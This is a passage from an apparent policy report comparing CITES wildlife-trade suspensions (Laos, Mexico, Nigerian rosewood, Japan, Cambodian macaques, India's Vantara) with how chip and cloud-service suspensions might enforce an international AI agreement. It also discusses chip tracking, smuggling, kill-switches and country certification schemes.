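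The Committee lifted the suspension on 4 November 2026. UA.News based its account of the decision on Gerald Flynn's 12 November report in Mongabay's *Cites News*. By the time of the decision, Laos could show enforcement as well as training courses. Officials had inspected 25 shops, ordered six to close and detained 27 foreigners. Laos's annual reports listed 13 seizures between December 2024 and June 2026, and in August officers seized more than 1,755 kilograms of ivory in one province.

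Some conservationists called the decision premature. Debbie Banks of EIA said Laos still had to prosecute the companies and people who lead the trafficking networks. EIA had urged the Committee to wait for prosecutions and convictions. Laos was also seeking permission for companies to export macaques (monkeys used in medical research), and EIA alleged that one of them had reportedly trafficked ivory and rhino horn, and owned a tiger farm.

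The critics have a good case based on the wording of the 2023 recommendations. The Committee had asked for prosecutions of organised smuggling, and closing six shops and detaining 27 foreigners does not amount to that. The Committee's defenders can answer that it never required Laos to meet every recommendation, that the Guide allows a suspension to end after sufficient progress, and that Laos remains under monitoring. A government whose first real seizures go unrewarded may also see little reason to make more.

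The Committee kept separate control over the trade Laos wanted most, the export of live captive-bred macaques. Before exporting any, Laos must set annual quotas for three registered breeding facilities, identify each animal reliably, reconcile the facilities' records and inspect shipments. The main worry is that dealers will catch wild monkeys and sell them as captive-bred. The National University of Laos estimates the country has 30,586 long-tailed macaques, while Mark Jones of the charity Born Free cites field data suggesting that only a few hundred may remain. With estimates so far apart, officials cannot say how many wild animals the breeding farms could take without harming the species.

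### Mexico

The Mexican suspension ended within weeks. The totoaba is a large fish from the Gulf of California whose swim bladder sells for high prices in Asia for use in traditional medicine. The vaquita drowns in nets set illegally for totoaba. Mexico presented a plan to protect the totoaba in late February 2023. On 27 March the Secretariat notified the Parties that the plan was inadequate and that they should suspend all commercial trade in listed species with Mexico.

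Mexico had received the decision three days earlier. On the day of the announcement, its government complained of unfair treatment but promised to send a delegation to Geneva, according to *Mexico failed the totoaba*, a Reuters report by Barrera and Pulice. By 21 April CITES had lifted the suspension, after the two sides met to work out a plan, according to *CITES lifts sanctions on Mexico related to illegal fishing, vaquita protections* (2023) by CFSI, a Californian seafood industry body. The suspension therefore lasted at most 25 days.

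Suspending the totoaba trade alone would have achieved little, because commercial trade in the wild fish was already illegal. The pressure came from Mexico's other exports. CFSI mentions more than 3,000 commercially exported items, including crocodile and snake skins, mahogany, pet reptiles, orchids and cactus. The people who sold them had no connection with the totoaba, but they gave the government a reason to negotiate at once. Laos had much less legal wildlife trade to lose and held out for almost three years. The comparison is imperfect because Mexico only had to produce an acceptable plan, while Laos had to address 17 recommendations.

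Mexico kept to its commitments after the suspension ended, at least on paper, and by November 2026 it had met most of the targets in its action plan. It would probably have done less if it had filed the plan only to end the suspension. But meeting those targets does not necessarily mean that there are fewer illegal nets in the vaquita's habitat. The Committee also had less influence once trade resumed, which may partly explain why it was lenient about the unmet targets.

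### West African rosewood

In November 2018 the Committee recommended suspending trade in West African rosewood with Nigeria, but other countries where the tree grows could still export it. Five years later the suspension was still in force, and would remain so until Nigeria could prove that its harvest was sustainable. Meanwhile, illegal trade in the species had "ballooned" in Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Togo, according to TRAFFIC's *How is CITES sharpening its teeth for better compliance*.

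TRAFFIC calls these the surrounding countries, but only Cameroon and Chad border Nigeria. The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau lie well over a thousand kilometres to the west. Some Nigerian logs may have left through Cameroon with false papers, but smugglers are unlikely to have taken them as far as the Gambia. Buyers more likely turned to whichever countries still had trees and weak controls.

TRAFFIC gives no volumes or dates, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Illegal logging could have spread even if Nigeria had kept exporting, because demand for rosewood may have been rising everywhere or loggers may have used up the most accessible Nigerian trees. A proper test would compare each country's rosewood exports before and after November 2018, and check whether exports from the countries where the rosewood grows rose faster than exports of similar timber.

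The Committee acted as if trade had moved to neighbouring countries, starting an accelerated procedure for every country where the tree grows. This removes the advantage of moving trade to a neighbour, but the procedure began more than two years after the Nigerian suspension.

Under a CITES suspension, the suspended country sells the goods, so its customers go elsewhere. A state under an AI suspension would usually be the buyer and would look for another seller. The practical lesson is similar, because an AI suspension would work only if the other possible suppliers joined from the start.

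### What lawful traders lost

A country-wide suspension also stops exports by people who have done nothing wrong, and can cut income that supports conservation. Evidence of actual losses is scarce. CFSI's list for Mexico covers goods that the suspension could have blocked. The suspension lasted 25 days, so many of the exporters may only have been delayed.

Laotian exporters faced a longer interruption. The exemption for plants with export quotas came about sixteen months after the suspension began, which suggests that the Committee saw little reason to keep punishing plant growers for what happened in ivory shops and on tiger farms. The exemption probably didn't reduce the Committee's influence much, because it excluded macaques. An earlier exemption would have spared lawful traders more of the interruption, but Laos first had to do the scientific work for the quotas and publish them.

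## Which countries are suspended and which are not

All 31 suspensions in force in March 2023 fell on developing states, according to Voigt and Scanlon. About three-quarters of CITES Parties are developing countries, so a list of that length chosen by chance would probably have included a few rich ones. Laos and Mexico, whose traders lost business in 2023, are both usually classed as developing countries. Scanlon reported that the number of suspensions was still just over 30 in January 2024.

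### Why rich countries might escape

The most innocent explanation is weak administration. Most country-wide suspensions are for missing laws or reports, and rich states with well-staffed environment ministries rarely lack either. Species-level suspensions often follow missing field surveys, which poor governments struggle to pay for. The treaty also places most of the work on the exporting country, and the Review of Significant Trade looks only at exports, so a rich country could have a large illegal market for imported wildlife without coming under that review.

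Another explanation is that importers can do without the goods they lose in a suspension, such as Madagascan geckos. If so, Parties are likely to resist a suspension when one of their domestic industries depends on the supply.

A third possibility is that political influence protects some countries from suspension. A government with diplomatic weight can lobby members of the Standing Committee, who may want its support on other issues. If so, the committee would treat such governments leniently even when no valuable trade is at stake.

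The list of 31 is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because a poor country with little trade and few allies fits all of them. The more informative cases are countries where the Secretariat or the Committee found serious faults, but which have capable officials, valuable exports or powerful allies.

### Japan's sei whales

Japanese ships used to catch sei whales on the high seas of the North Pacific under a research programme. Under CITES, landing such a catch is "introduction from the sea". The sei whale is an Appendix I species, so the country where the ship lands must certify that the specimen will not be used for primarily commercial purposes. Japan issued the certificates, and the meat went on sale. Japan argued that the international whaling convention obliged it to sell the meat and that all the proceeds paid for research, according to the International Institute for Sustainable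 Development (IISD 2018).

In October 2018 the Committee found that landing the meat and blubber did not comply with the treaty. It also faulted Japan's certificates and the codes in its annual reports. It recommended immediate remedial action and asked for a report by 1 February 2019. Japan agreed to stop issuing new certificates, and Parties found its cooperation highly commendable despite what the Bulletin called a "clear violation of the Convention".

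At the same meeting, the Committee immediately suspended trade in Siamese rosewood from Laos, although Laos had also accepted its recommendations and promised to report by the same date. Under the Guide to CITES compliance procedures, suspension is for a Party that shows no intention to comply. The two governments' answers in Sochi were much alike in that respect.

The difference can be partly defended. Japan's breach ended when it stopped issuing certificates, whereas Laotian timber was leaving on permits that other countries had to refuse. Suspending trade in sei whales would have achieved little, because the whales went straight from the ocean to Japanese ports without passing through foreign customs. Only a wider suspension would have hurt Japan, and the Committee could reasonably have thought that disproportionate. However, Japan's officials had issued the certificates on an interpretation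 that suited its whalers, so weak administration does not explain the breach.

In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission, stopped whaling on the high seas and began commercial whaling in its own waters. The CITES rule on introduction from the sea does not apply there, so Japan ended its breach while continuing to hunt whales.

Japan has also kept a legal domestic market for ivory. It argues that CITES should deal only with international trade, although it agreed to a resolution that calls on Parties to close domestic markets that contribute to poaching or illegal trade. In 2022 the Parties agreed to analyse seizure data for countries with legal markets, if feasible. According to EIA, they dropped the analysis in February 2025 because they could not agree on which countries to include. EIA had advocated the analysis but considered this outcome acceptable, so this is weak evidence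 that Japan was being protected.

### Cambodia's monkeys

Cambodia is a better test of whether importers avoid suspending trade in goods they need. Its farms sell long-tailed macaques, the monkeys researchers use most often to test drug safety. It exported more than 182,000 of them between 2020 and 2024, according to UA.News' *CITES reports minimal progress by Cambodia in controlling macaque exports*. Trade in live primates exceeded $516 million in 2023, and the biggest buyers were the United States ($122 million) and Japan ($96 million), according to Mongabay's *CITES rejects proposed suspension of Cambodian monkey exports* (2025).

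As in Laos, the suspicion is that some farms sell wild monkeys as captive-bred. Five of Cambodia's six farms had reported three offspring per female every two years, according to Mongabay's *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long tailed macaque trade* (2025). That is one birth every eight months, and pregnancy alone lasts more than five months. In December 2024 an assessment for the Animals Committee, which drew on an American analysis, called the rate "impossible on a regular basis". The US Fish and Wildlife Service had investigated the trade for five years, but in 2024 an American court acquitted the Cambodian wildlife official who stood trial.

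The Standing Committee considered a suspension for Cambodia on 4 February 2025. Much of the evidence against Cambodia had come from the US government's wildlife agency. Cambodia objected that it had already explained its birth rates and that the Americans had used its data without consent. Japan, speaking for Asia, said that the proposal did not follow CITES procedures because the Animals Committee had not itself decided to recommend a suspension. The United States had asked the Committee a day earlier to defer any decision that would take effect immediately, so that the new Trump administration could familiarise itself with CITES. Canada, China, Kuwait, Poland and the United States agreed to wait.

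Canada's delegate disclosed that Canadian laboratories worked with one Cambodian institution, and said that officials verified each import and were confident the animals had been captive-bred. The American and Japanese delegates did not mention their countries' purchases. The chair called on only one observer, the National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), an American lobby group that complained of having had two weeks' notice. NABR's board includes a vice-president of Charles River Laboratories, a research company that the US Department of Justice had subpoenaed over its Cambodian suppliers. The chair did not call on Born Free's observer, who was also in the room.

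NABR (2025) praised the decision as support for a fair, science-based review. In *International Body Punts Decision on Cambodia Monkey Trade* (2025), the animal rights group PETA blamed "backroom deals". The two largest buyers wanted a delay, as the dependence explanation predicts. But others besides importers accepted it. Poland supported a suspension in principle and agreed to wait if Cambodia supplied written evidence. The delay also required Cambodia to host inspections, produce logbooks for its captive-bred monkeys and submit more data on births by November.

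The Secretariat visited Cambodia in June 2025. In November it praised the country's openness and its commitment to better laws and tracing, and issued six recommendations. NABR (2025) announced that CITES had found Cambodia "in compliance with international laws and requirements". The passages it quoted do not establish compliance, because a government committed to improving its laws has presumably not finished doing so. PETA (2025) accused the Secretariat of relying on compromised information and asked the Secretary-General to resign.

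The Secretariat's report of October 2026 gave the critics more support. It found insufficient evidence that Cambodia had fully carried out any of the six recommendations. Flynn describes some of the gaps:

- The Secretariat asked for copies of all export permits and received five samples.
- Officials are supposed to destroy a monkey's neck tag after export, so that no farm can reuse it on a wild animal. Exporters often just attached the tags loosely to cages.
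- Cambodia had postponed its microchipping programme, which is meant to replace the tags, from 2026 to 2028.
- Farms still restocked with wild monkeys, although nobody had surveyed the wild population. Cambodia appeared to believe that animals caught in public areas were not wild.

A spokesman for the Cambodian agriculture ministry replied that "unproven claims do not constitute fact".

The Committee was due to discuss Cambodia again in November 2026, but press accounts of its decisions on Laos, Mexico and India do not report the outcome. By then, Cambodia had continued trading for 21 months after the Committee first considered a suspension. Laos, which wanted to sell the same species, had to accept new safeguards before it could export any. Both are poor countries with doubtful breeding farms, but Cambodia was already a major supplier. Laos also had a long record of trafficking in other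 species, so the contrast doesn't prove that the Committee treated the two countries differently because of the laboratories.

### India and the Vantara zoo

India's case concerned imports by Vantara, a private zoo and rescue centre in Gujarat founded by Anant Ambani, whose family controls the Reliance conglomerate. Mongabay India reports that Vantara has imported more than 40,000 animals, including cheetahs, chimpanzees and orangutans. Several Parties raised concerns, and the Secretariat sent a team in September 2025. The team found that India's records did not match those of exporting countries and that officials had not adequately checked the origin of some animals. The Secretariat recommended that India stop importing Appendix I species until it had improved its checks.

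India asked the Secretariat to withdraw the report, which it considered procedurally flawed, incomplete and unfair, according to Northeast Now's *CITES decision on India*. At the Committee's meeting on 23 November, India argued that a suspension was disproportionate without "any demonstrated non-compliance". The United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Kuwait and Kenya called the measure premature. Japan also backed India, according to Reuters' *UN body clears India's imports of endangered animals, reverses decision on Vantara* (2025). Belgium, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland wanted to keep the recommendation. The chair, Naimah Aziz, saw too little support for it, and the Secretariat withdrew it.

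None of India's supporters obviously depended on its wildlife trade, so political protection is a better explanation than dependence here. Daniela Freyer of the German conservation group ProWildlife, who attended, said the recommendation "apparently fell victim to political bargaining". She was especially disappointed by the United States, which had also pushed for softer wording in the remaining measures.

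Yet India also had a good argument under the Guide, which reserves suspension for failures that are "unresolved and persistent". The Secretariat had visited only two months earlier, so any failures could hardly be called persistent. Oman, by contrast, had more than five years between its first warning and its suspension. Meganne Natali, a legal consultant on wildlife crime, replied that precaution makes most sense while nobody can yet confirm that the imports are legal. That is a better argument for a short pause on permits during an investigation than for a sanction. The Guide has no such interim measure, so the Secretariat had to propose a suspension, which looked like a punishment.

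The Committee kept other recommendations after the withdrawal, including that India verify questionable permits with the countries that had issued them. Some Indian media still treated the withdrawal as an acquittal, and ABP Live's *CITES Meeting Backs India, Says No Case Against Vantara* reported that CITES had closed the matter. In November 2026 the Committee asked India for another report and told the Secretariat to review 11 cases with unresolved questions about how animals reached Vantara, according to National Herald's *Earthshot prize venue choice draws criticism over Reliance's fossil fuel links*, which cites The Guardian.

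India changed some of its practice without a suspension. Joshi reports in *12-month self-imposed moratorium on animal imports* that Vantara announced a voluntary 12-month halt to imports. The halt runs from 5 June 2026, when Vantara's last animals arrived, more than six months after the Committee declined to stop the imports. That September, 27 non-profit organisations asked Vantara to make the halt permanent, Nitnaware reports in *Permanently end wild animal imports*.

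On 16 October the government issued a revised procedure for checking imports, after consulting the Secretariat. The revision was not due to CITES alone, because India's Supreme Court had given directions on the matter in May, according to Mint's *Supreme Court declines fresh probe into Vantara*. In December the court referred to a larger bench the closely related question of whether a foreign export permit relieves Indian officials of making their own checks. It also barred new inquiries in India into imports it had already examined, which may limit how far Indian officials can help the Secretariat with the 11 cases.

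There is direct evidence of lobbying, but not that it worked. According to Madhyamam's Malayalam report *'വൻതാര'യുടെ ലോബിയിങ്*, British documents released under freedom of information law show that a firm called Checkmate Government Relations asked the United Kingdom, which was due to chair the November 2026 meeting, to take a more favourable view of India's conduct. British officials met Vantara's representative but declined an invitation to visit, to protect their impartiality, and an internal note advised ministers to avoid official contact. Vantara says it did not hire or pay the lobbyists, who worked for free.

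### Richer states that faced action

Wealth has not always protected a country from suspension. In 1992 the Committee recommended suspending trade with Italy because Italy was enforcing the treaty poorly. Italy's large leather industry used imported reptile skins, so the measure threatened a trade of some value. The Committee lifted the suspension in 1993, after Italy tightened its law.

Italy's suspension would be hard to repeat because goods now move between EU countries without customs checks, so outsiders could not easily shut out one member state unless the others helped. More recently, another large economy, Mexico, had its trade in CITES-listed species suspended, though only for a few weeks in 2023.

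China came close to a suspension in 1993, when the CITES Standing Committee asked Parties to consider measures up to a ban on wildlife trade with China and Taiwan over rhinoceros horn and tiger parts. The next year, the United States banned wildlife imports from Taiwan but not from China, though the charges against them were similar. China's greater political and commercial weight probably contributed to the difference.

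In November 2023 the Committee considered the Secretariat's cases against the European Union over captive-bred animals, China over live elephants, and the United Kingdom over peregrine falcons. It did not suspend trade with any of them. China had voluntarily stopped importing live elephants in 2019, and conservation scientists do not consider peregrine falcons threatened. Scanlon thought the Secretariat had brought the elephant and falcon cases in a way that was inconsistent with past practice.

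These cases suggest that the Secretariat scrutinizes powerful states too, and that any protection they get comes later, when the Committee decides. In the Indian and Cambodian cases, the Committee rejected or postponed what the Secretariat had proposed. African, Asian and Latin American members together hold most of the Committee's regional seats, so it is not made up mainly of rich countries. Kenya and Indonesia defended India, while most of the Europeans wanted to keep the measure against it.

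An AI agreement would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, and CITES has never fully suspended trade with either. Its long list of suspended developing countries is therefore poor evidence that a similar procedure would work against those two.

### Complaints about consistency

Scanlon's criticism of the procedure came largely from the 2023 meeting, where governments questioned why the Secretariat had chosen particular cases, whether its factual findings were accurate, and whether its proposals were proportionate. He warned that compliance should not be "akin to a game of chance". He argued that a reasonable disagreement over how to read the treaty should rarely become a compliance case, because national courts or the treaty's dispute provision can deal with it.

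He also expected that governments that find the process adversarial may stop inviting the Secretariat's missions. India, for example, let a team in and faced a proposed suspension within two months. But Cambodia's offer to host inspections helped it postpone a suspension, and a government that refuses a visit may look as if it has something to hide.

Scanlon has ties to both sides of this argument. He used to run the Secretariat, and according to Madhyamam, Vantara has since appointed him to oversee its operations. His article dates from early 2024, well before the dispute over India, but anyone who applies it to that case should know about the appointment.

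Campaign groups make nearly the opposite complaint, that the Committee is too slow to punish. Jones's *CITES CoP20* lists the outcomes on Cambodian macaques and on India among the disappointments of late 2025. Lisa Jones-Engel of PETA told Mongabay that the system was "rigged". Both complaints could be right, because the Committee may move too fast against a small state that lacks a law and too slowly against a large exporter with suspicious permits.

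The Secretariat told Flynn that it could not comment on ongoing compliance issues, so its defence has to come from its documents and record. It can point out that it proposed action against India and Cambodia, and that governments made the final decisions. It has a weaker defence for the Committee's failure to record its reasons, which it admitted in 2016. A short published explanation of why Japan kept its trade and Laos did not would have let other governments judge whether the difference was fair.

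### Help as an alternative

The 2022 Conference directed the Secretariat to set up a Compliance Assistance Programme to help Parties meet their obligations. Scanlon cites an analysis that found a preference for support over sanctions. Governments have an obvious reason to prefer support, but it is also right in principle if weak administration explains most suspensions, because suspended countries would then need lawyers and biologists more than punishment.

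There is some evidence that trade can improve without a suspension. Opening the February 2025 meeting, Secretary-General Ivonne Higuero listed progress on compliance in the African teak trade among recent successes, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025* (2025). African teak is another name for the hardwood in the Cameroonian case, which the Committee closed at that meeting. But Cameroon knew throughout that the Committee could suspend its trade, so its case does not show what help would achieve without that threat.

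Outside help is not always enough. Donor-funded training changed little in Laos while some officials profited from the trade. Legal advice did help Oman, because its main obstacle was an unfinished law.

Assistance is also limited by money. The Secretariat has to fund visits, legal advice and wildlife surveys from its small budget or from donors, while a suspension costs it little more than a notice to the Parties. The temptation to suspend is therefore strongest where help would do the most good. Assistance would also have made no difference to Japan's whaling, because Japan needed no help understanding the rules.

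## How AI chips and services differ from wildlife as things to withhold

CITES has rarely suspended trade with a powerful state. Chips and AI services might make a better sanction than wildlife because few companies can supply them and many buyers depend on them. But they also have weaknesses that wildlife lacks, and whether their strengths outweigh these depends on the target. A small buyer imports its AI chips or rents them abroad, while a large buyer such as China also makes its own. The target could also be a supplier state such as the United States.

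The table compares an AI suspension with a CITES suspension of a similar country. "Stronger" means the feature would put more pressure on the government, or pressure it sooner.

| Feature of AI chips and services | Small buyer | Large buyer with a chip industry | Supplier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target loses supplies instead of customers | Stronger | Somewhat stronger | Weaker, since it sells more than it buys |
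| A few states control the supply | Stronger | Stronger while its own chips lag behind | Weaker, since it is one of those states |
| Delivered chips keep working | Weaker | Much weaker | Much weaker |
| Sellers can cut off services at once | Much stronger | Somewhat stronger | Little difference |
| AI matters to national security | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
| Harm can come quickly | Weaker, unless the target rents its chips | Weaker | Weaker |
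| The target may build substitutes | Little difference | Weaker over time | Weaker |

### Losing supplies instead of customers

When CITES suspends trade with a country, its wildlife exporters lose customers, and the government may not care much about those exporters. An AI suspension would cut off a country that buys chips and services, so its banks, universities and ministries would lose a tool they use and would all complain to the government. A small importing country would probably feel more pressure than most countries that CITES has suspended, but the sanction would also hurt many more people who had no part in the breach.

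Chip suspensions would also cost more to impose than wildlife suspensions. Importing countries can do without most of the wildlife they refuse, but a chip company that has to stop selling to a country loses revenue. It would probably lobby its government, as the American research lobby did over Cambodian monkeys. Companies would have little reason to fight the suspension of a small buyer, but they would resist a suspension of China much harder.

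It is difficult to withhold AI chips from a state that supplies them. The United States does depend on a Taiwanese company, which makes most of the leading chips that American companies design. Taiwan could in principle stop deliveries, but it is very unlikely to because it relies on American military support. A more realistic option is for other members to close their markets, as they do under CITES, by refusing American AI services. American companies would then lose foreign customers, but the members would have to give up some of the best AI systems, which is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up one country's ginseng.

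### A few factories and millions of chips

Wildlife comes from forests and seas in nearly every country, and AI chips from a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, survey proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements and describe the supply chain:

- TSMC, the Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory.
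- Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, which nobody can do for a wild parrot. As a last resort, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible today, because the plants are too large and complex.

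Concentrated supply would also limit the kind of displacement seen in the rosewood trade, because a suspended buyer of advanced chips would have few other sellers. But any one of those sellers could defeat the suspension. China is the most likely to do so, since it has its own chip industry and could offer a suspended country chips that are slower but good enough. Existing export-control groups, such as the one for missile technology, have a "no undercut" policy for this problem, under which members do not sell what another member has refused to sell.

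Chips are harder to track once they have left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research institute Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

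Smugglers already move restricted chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. That quantity matters because some proposed limits are low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. It puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so $160 million would buy roughly 5,000. If each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time, 5,000 chips would reach the limit in a little over two days. The same proposal would let anyone keep 16 chips outside a monitored facility, and those would need about two years.

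A hidden site with 5,000 chips might also escape notice. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Suspension would still work better against a small buyer than a CITES suspension does against parrot smuggling, because running thousands of smuggled chips takes money and rare skills, which a large state has but a small buyer may not.

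### Chips already delivered, and services that can stop

A suspension stops new deliveries, but the chips a country already has keep working for years. Suppose a country would otherwise have doubled its stock every year. A suspension as short as Mexico's 25 days would leave it with about 5% fewer chips than planned. The shortfall would be 29% after six months and 72% after 22 months, the median length of the country-wide CITES suspensions with known dates. The effect would start small and grow, whereas a CITES suspension stops most legal exports within days. The shortfall would be smaller for a country whose stock was growing more slowly, and a buyer that expected a suspension could stock up first.

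This favours the states that matter most to the agreement, because they own the most chips. One technical answer is to make chips more like a service, so that they depend on their suppliers after the sale. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill-switches and three include firmware licences, under which a chip keeps running only while it has a valid licence. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, caution that hardware controls need further research and might require owners to refit or retire their existing chips.

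Buyers may also refuse such chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A government worried about hidden switches is unlikely to accept disclosed ones unless its rivals do too.

A cloud company rents out computing power over a network, so unlike a seller of delivered chips, it can cut off a customer within minutes and restore access as quickly. No wildlife sanction acts this fast. If a small buyer rents all its computing power, suspending services could stop a forbidden training run halfway through. China would lose much less because it has large cloud companies of its own, and the United States would lose almost nothing.

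Cutting off a whole country's cloud services would do great damage within a day if its hospitals and tax offices use the same cloud company as the developer that broke the rules. Suppliers could limit the harm by stopping only large training runs and allowing everyday use of finished models to continue. CITES similarly allows suspensions limited to particular species.

Services also cross borders without passing customs. A wildlife permit lists the country of origin, but a company from a suspended country can rent chips in a third country through a subsidiary whose name raises no suspicion. Even a rule based on the customer's headquarters, like the American one of November 2026, works only if cloud companies identify their customers. Scholefield and colleagues recommend "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which banks already do, and suggest that providers also report how much computing power each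 customer uses.

Some AI models cannot be withheld because anyone can download them and run them on their own chips. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are examples. Scher and colleagues estimate that training each took more than 10²⁴ operations, so a suspended country could keep using models that the agreement would no longer let anyone train.

### The H200 and the politics of supply

American policy on the H200 shows how a supplier state behaves when the goods have strategic value. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced its smuggling case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case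 by case. Its conditions included testing the chips in a US laboratory and limiting sales to half the quantity sold to American customers. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remained off limits.

China was wary of the offer. Its officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and in early 2026 they reportedly restricted purchases of the H200 as well, to protect demand for Chinese chips. Within a year of loosening sales of one class of chip, Washington restricted the rental of others through its November 2026 rule on remote access.

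A trade suspension takes away something a country would otherwise have, so existing export controls on AI chips weaken it as a threat. Oman could sell wildlife freely until January 2024 and wanted to do so again. China does not have normal access to the best American chips, so a threat to withhold them changes little. The United States would first have to offer China more access as the reward for compliance, which many American officials would see as giving up an advantage. A supplier could stop H200 deliveries after a breach, but the chips already delivered would stay in China.

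A suspended country might also doubt the motive for the suspension. No Party gains much by stopping Comoros from exporting wildlife, but the United States gains militarily and commercially whenever China has fewer chips. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an accusation was a pretext, and American officials would suspect the same of Chinese evidence against them. China could also retaliate by withholding other goods, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule. These high stakes make the sanction weaker against both powers, even though each would lose more than any country that CITES has suspended.

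The same stakes probably make enforcement easier against a small buyer. A government that regards AI as vital to its economy will answer the Secretariat's letters faster than one that gives little thought to its wildlife trade, and a small buyer cannot retaliate in kind. The main risk to the small buyer is that the supplier states suspend it for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

### Speed and substitutes

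CITES procedures are slow, and many species can survive the delay, but an AI breach may be over before the committee meets. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. A developer could build a data centre, train a forbidden model and copy its files abroad in the seventeen months before the first inspection report on Cameroonian timber was due. A later suspension could not undo the training, just as it cannot bring back a felled rosewood tree, and unlike the tree, a copied model can go on doing harm.

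A training run can finish quickly, which makes suspension less effective against any country. This matters least when the country rents its chips, because the supplier may notice the run and stop it. If the country owns its chips, the threat of suspension has to deter it before the run begins.

Replacing imported AI chips takes longer than replacing foreign buyers of wildlife. A country that cannot export its parrots may find some buyers at home, but a country that cannot import chips has to build an industry, which small buyers cannot do at a reasonable cost. China is already building one, and every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic producers. A sanction that supplier states often use against China would therefore become less effective, whereas CITES can suspend a country's wildlife trade several times without weakening the next suspension.

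Better algorithms can also substitute for newer chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is unclear how far future advances will require the newest chips, since improved methods may let developers build harmful systems on older ones. Members could lower the training limit in response, but they would then have to monitor more data centres, including smaller ones.

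### Certification of whole countries

The scheme by Trager and colleagues relies on trade more than any other published scheme. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum standards. A certified country would need laws that implement the standards and the capacity to enforce them. Companies would need licences to train large models, and data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips, would also need to be licensed. Licensed data centres could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers.

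Members would then refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, which would close markets much as a CITES suspension does. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. The import ban could hurt a supplier state, but customs officers would struggle to apply it because, although they can recognise a crocodile skin, they cannot tell by inspecting a car or a drug which AI model helped to design it.

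Trager and colleagues take the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering as their models. The aviation body audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts states with weak controls on a "grey" or a "black" list. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues concede that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. CITES has much the same problem, because better laws do not prove that smuggling has fallen.

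*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes a basic form of enforcement from a strong one. In the basic form, each country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states, as CITES Parties choose whether to follow a recommendation. In the strong form, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. This would remove the doubt that arises in the United States, where the law on endangered species doesn't mention the Standing Committee. Governments would also no longer need to find the political will to punish an offender, because the punishment would follow automatically unless they organised to prevent it.

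Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strong form would be harder to launch. If one or a few of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the scheme could fall back to the basic form or collapse. But Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that agreement among a few major players might be enough to begin.

Much of the procedure remains open:

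- **Who decides.** The organisation would certify countries, but it might be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies. The authors suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They do not settle how the board would vote on withdrawing a certificate.
- **After what warning.** They mention "some lead time" before countries must have enforcement provisions in their laws. That concerns the start of the scheme, and they set out no series of warnings for a certified country that begins to fail.
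- **How access returns.** Certification requires a country to achieve and maintain full compliance, and the organisation would help countries that ask. This is stricter than CITES, which can lift a suspension after sufficient progress. A new certificate might not restore the supply of chips either, because the authors expect certification to be necessary for exports but probably not sufficient.

The scheme would have less influence on China in particular if the United States could keep refusing chips to certified countries on other grounds, because China would have less reason to seek the certificate.

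Trager and colleagues are fairly confident that the restrictions would survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They rely on the health and security exceptions in the WTO's agreements on goods and services. A WTO panel might ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a milder one is reasonably available. A ban on chips for a country that refuses all oversight could pass this test, but a ban over a late report would probably fail because a milder measure would be available.

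### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much stricter agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restricts some research. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

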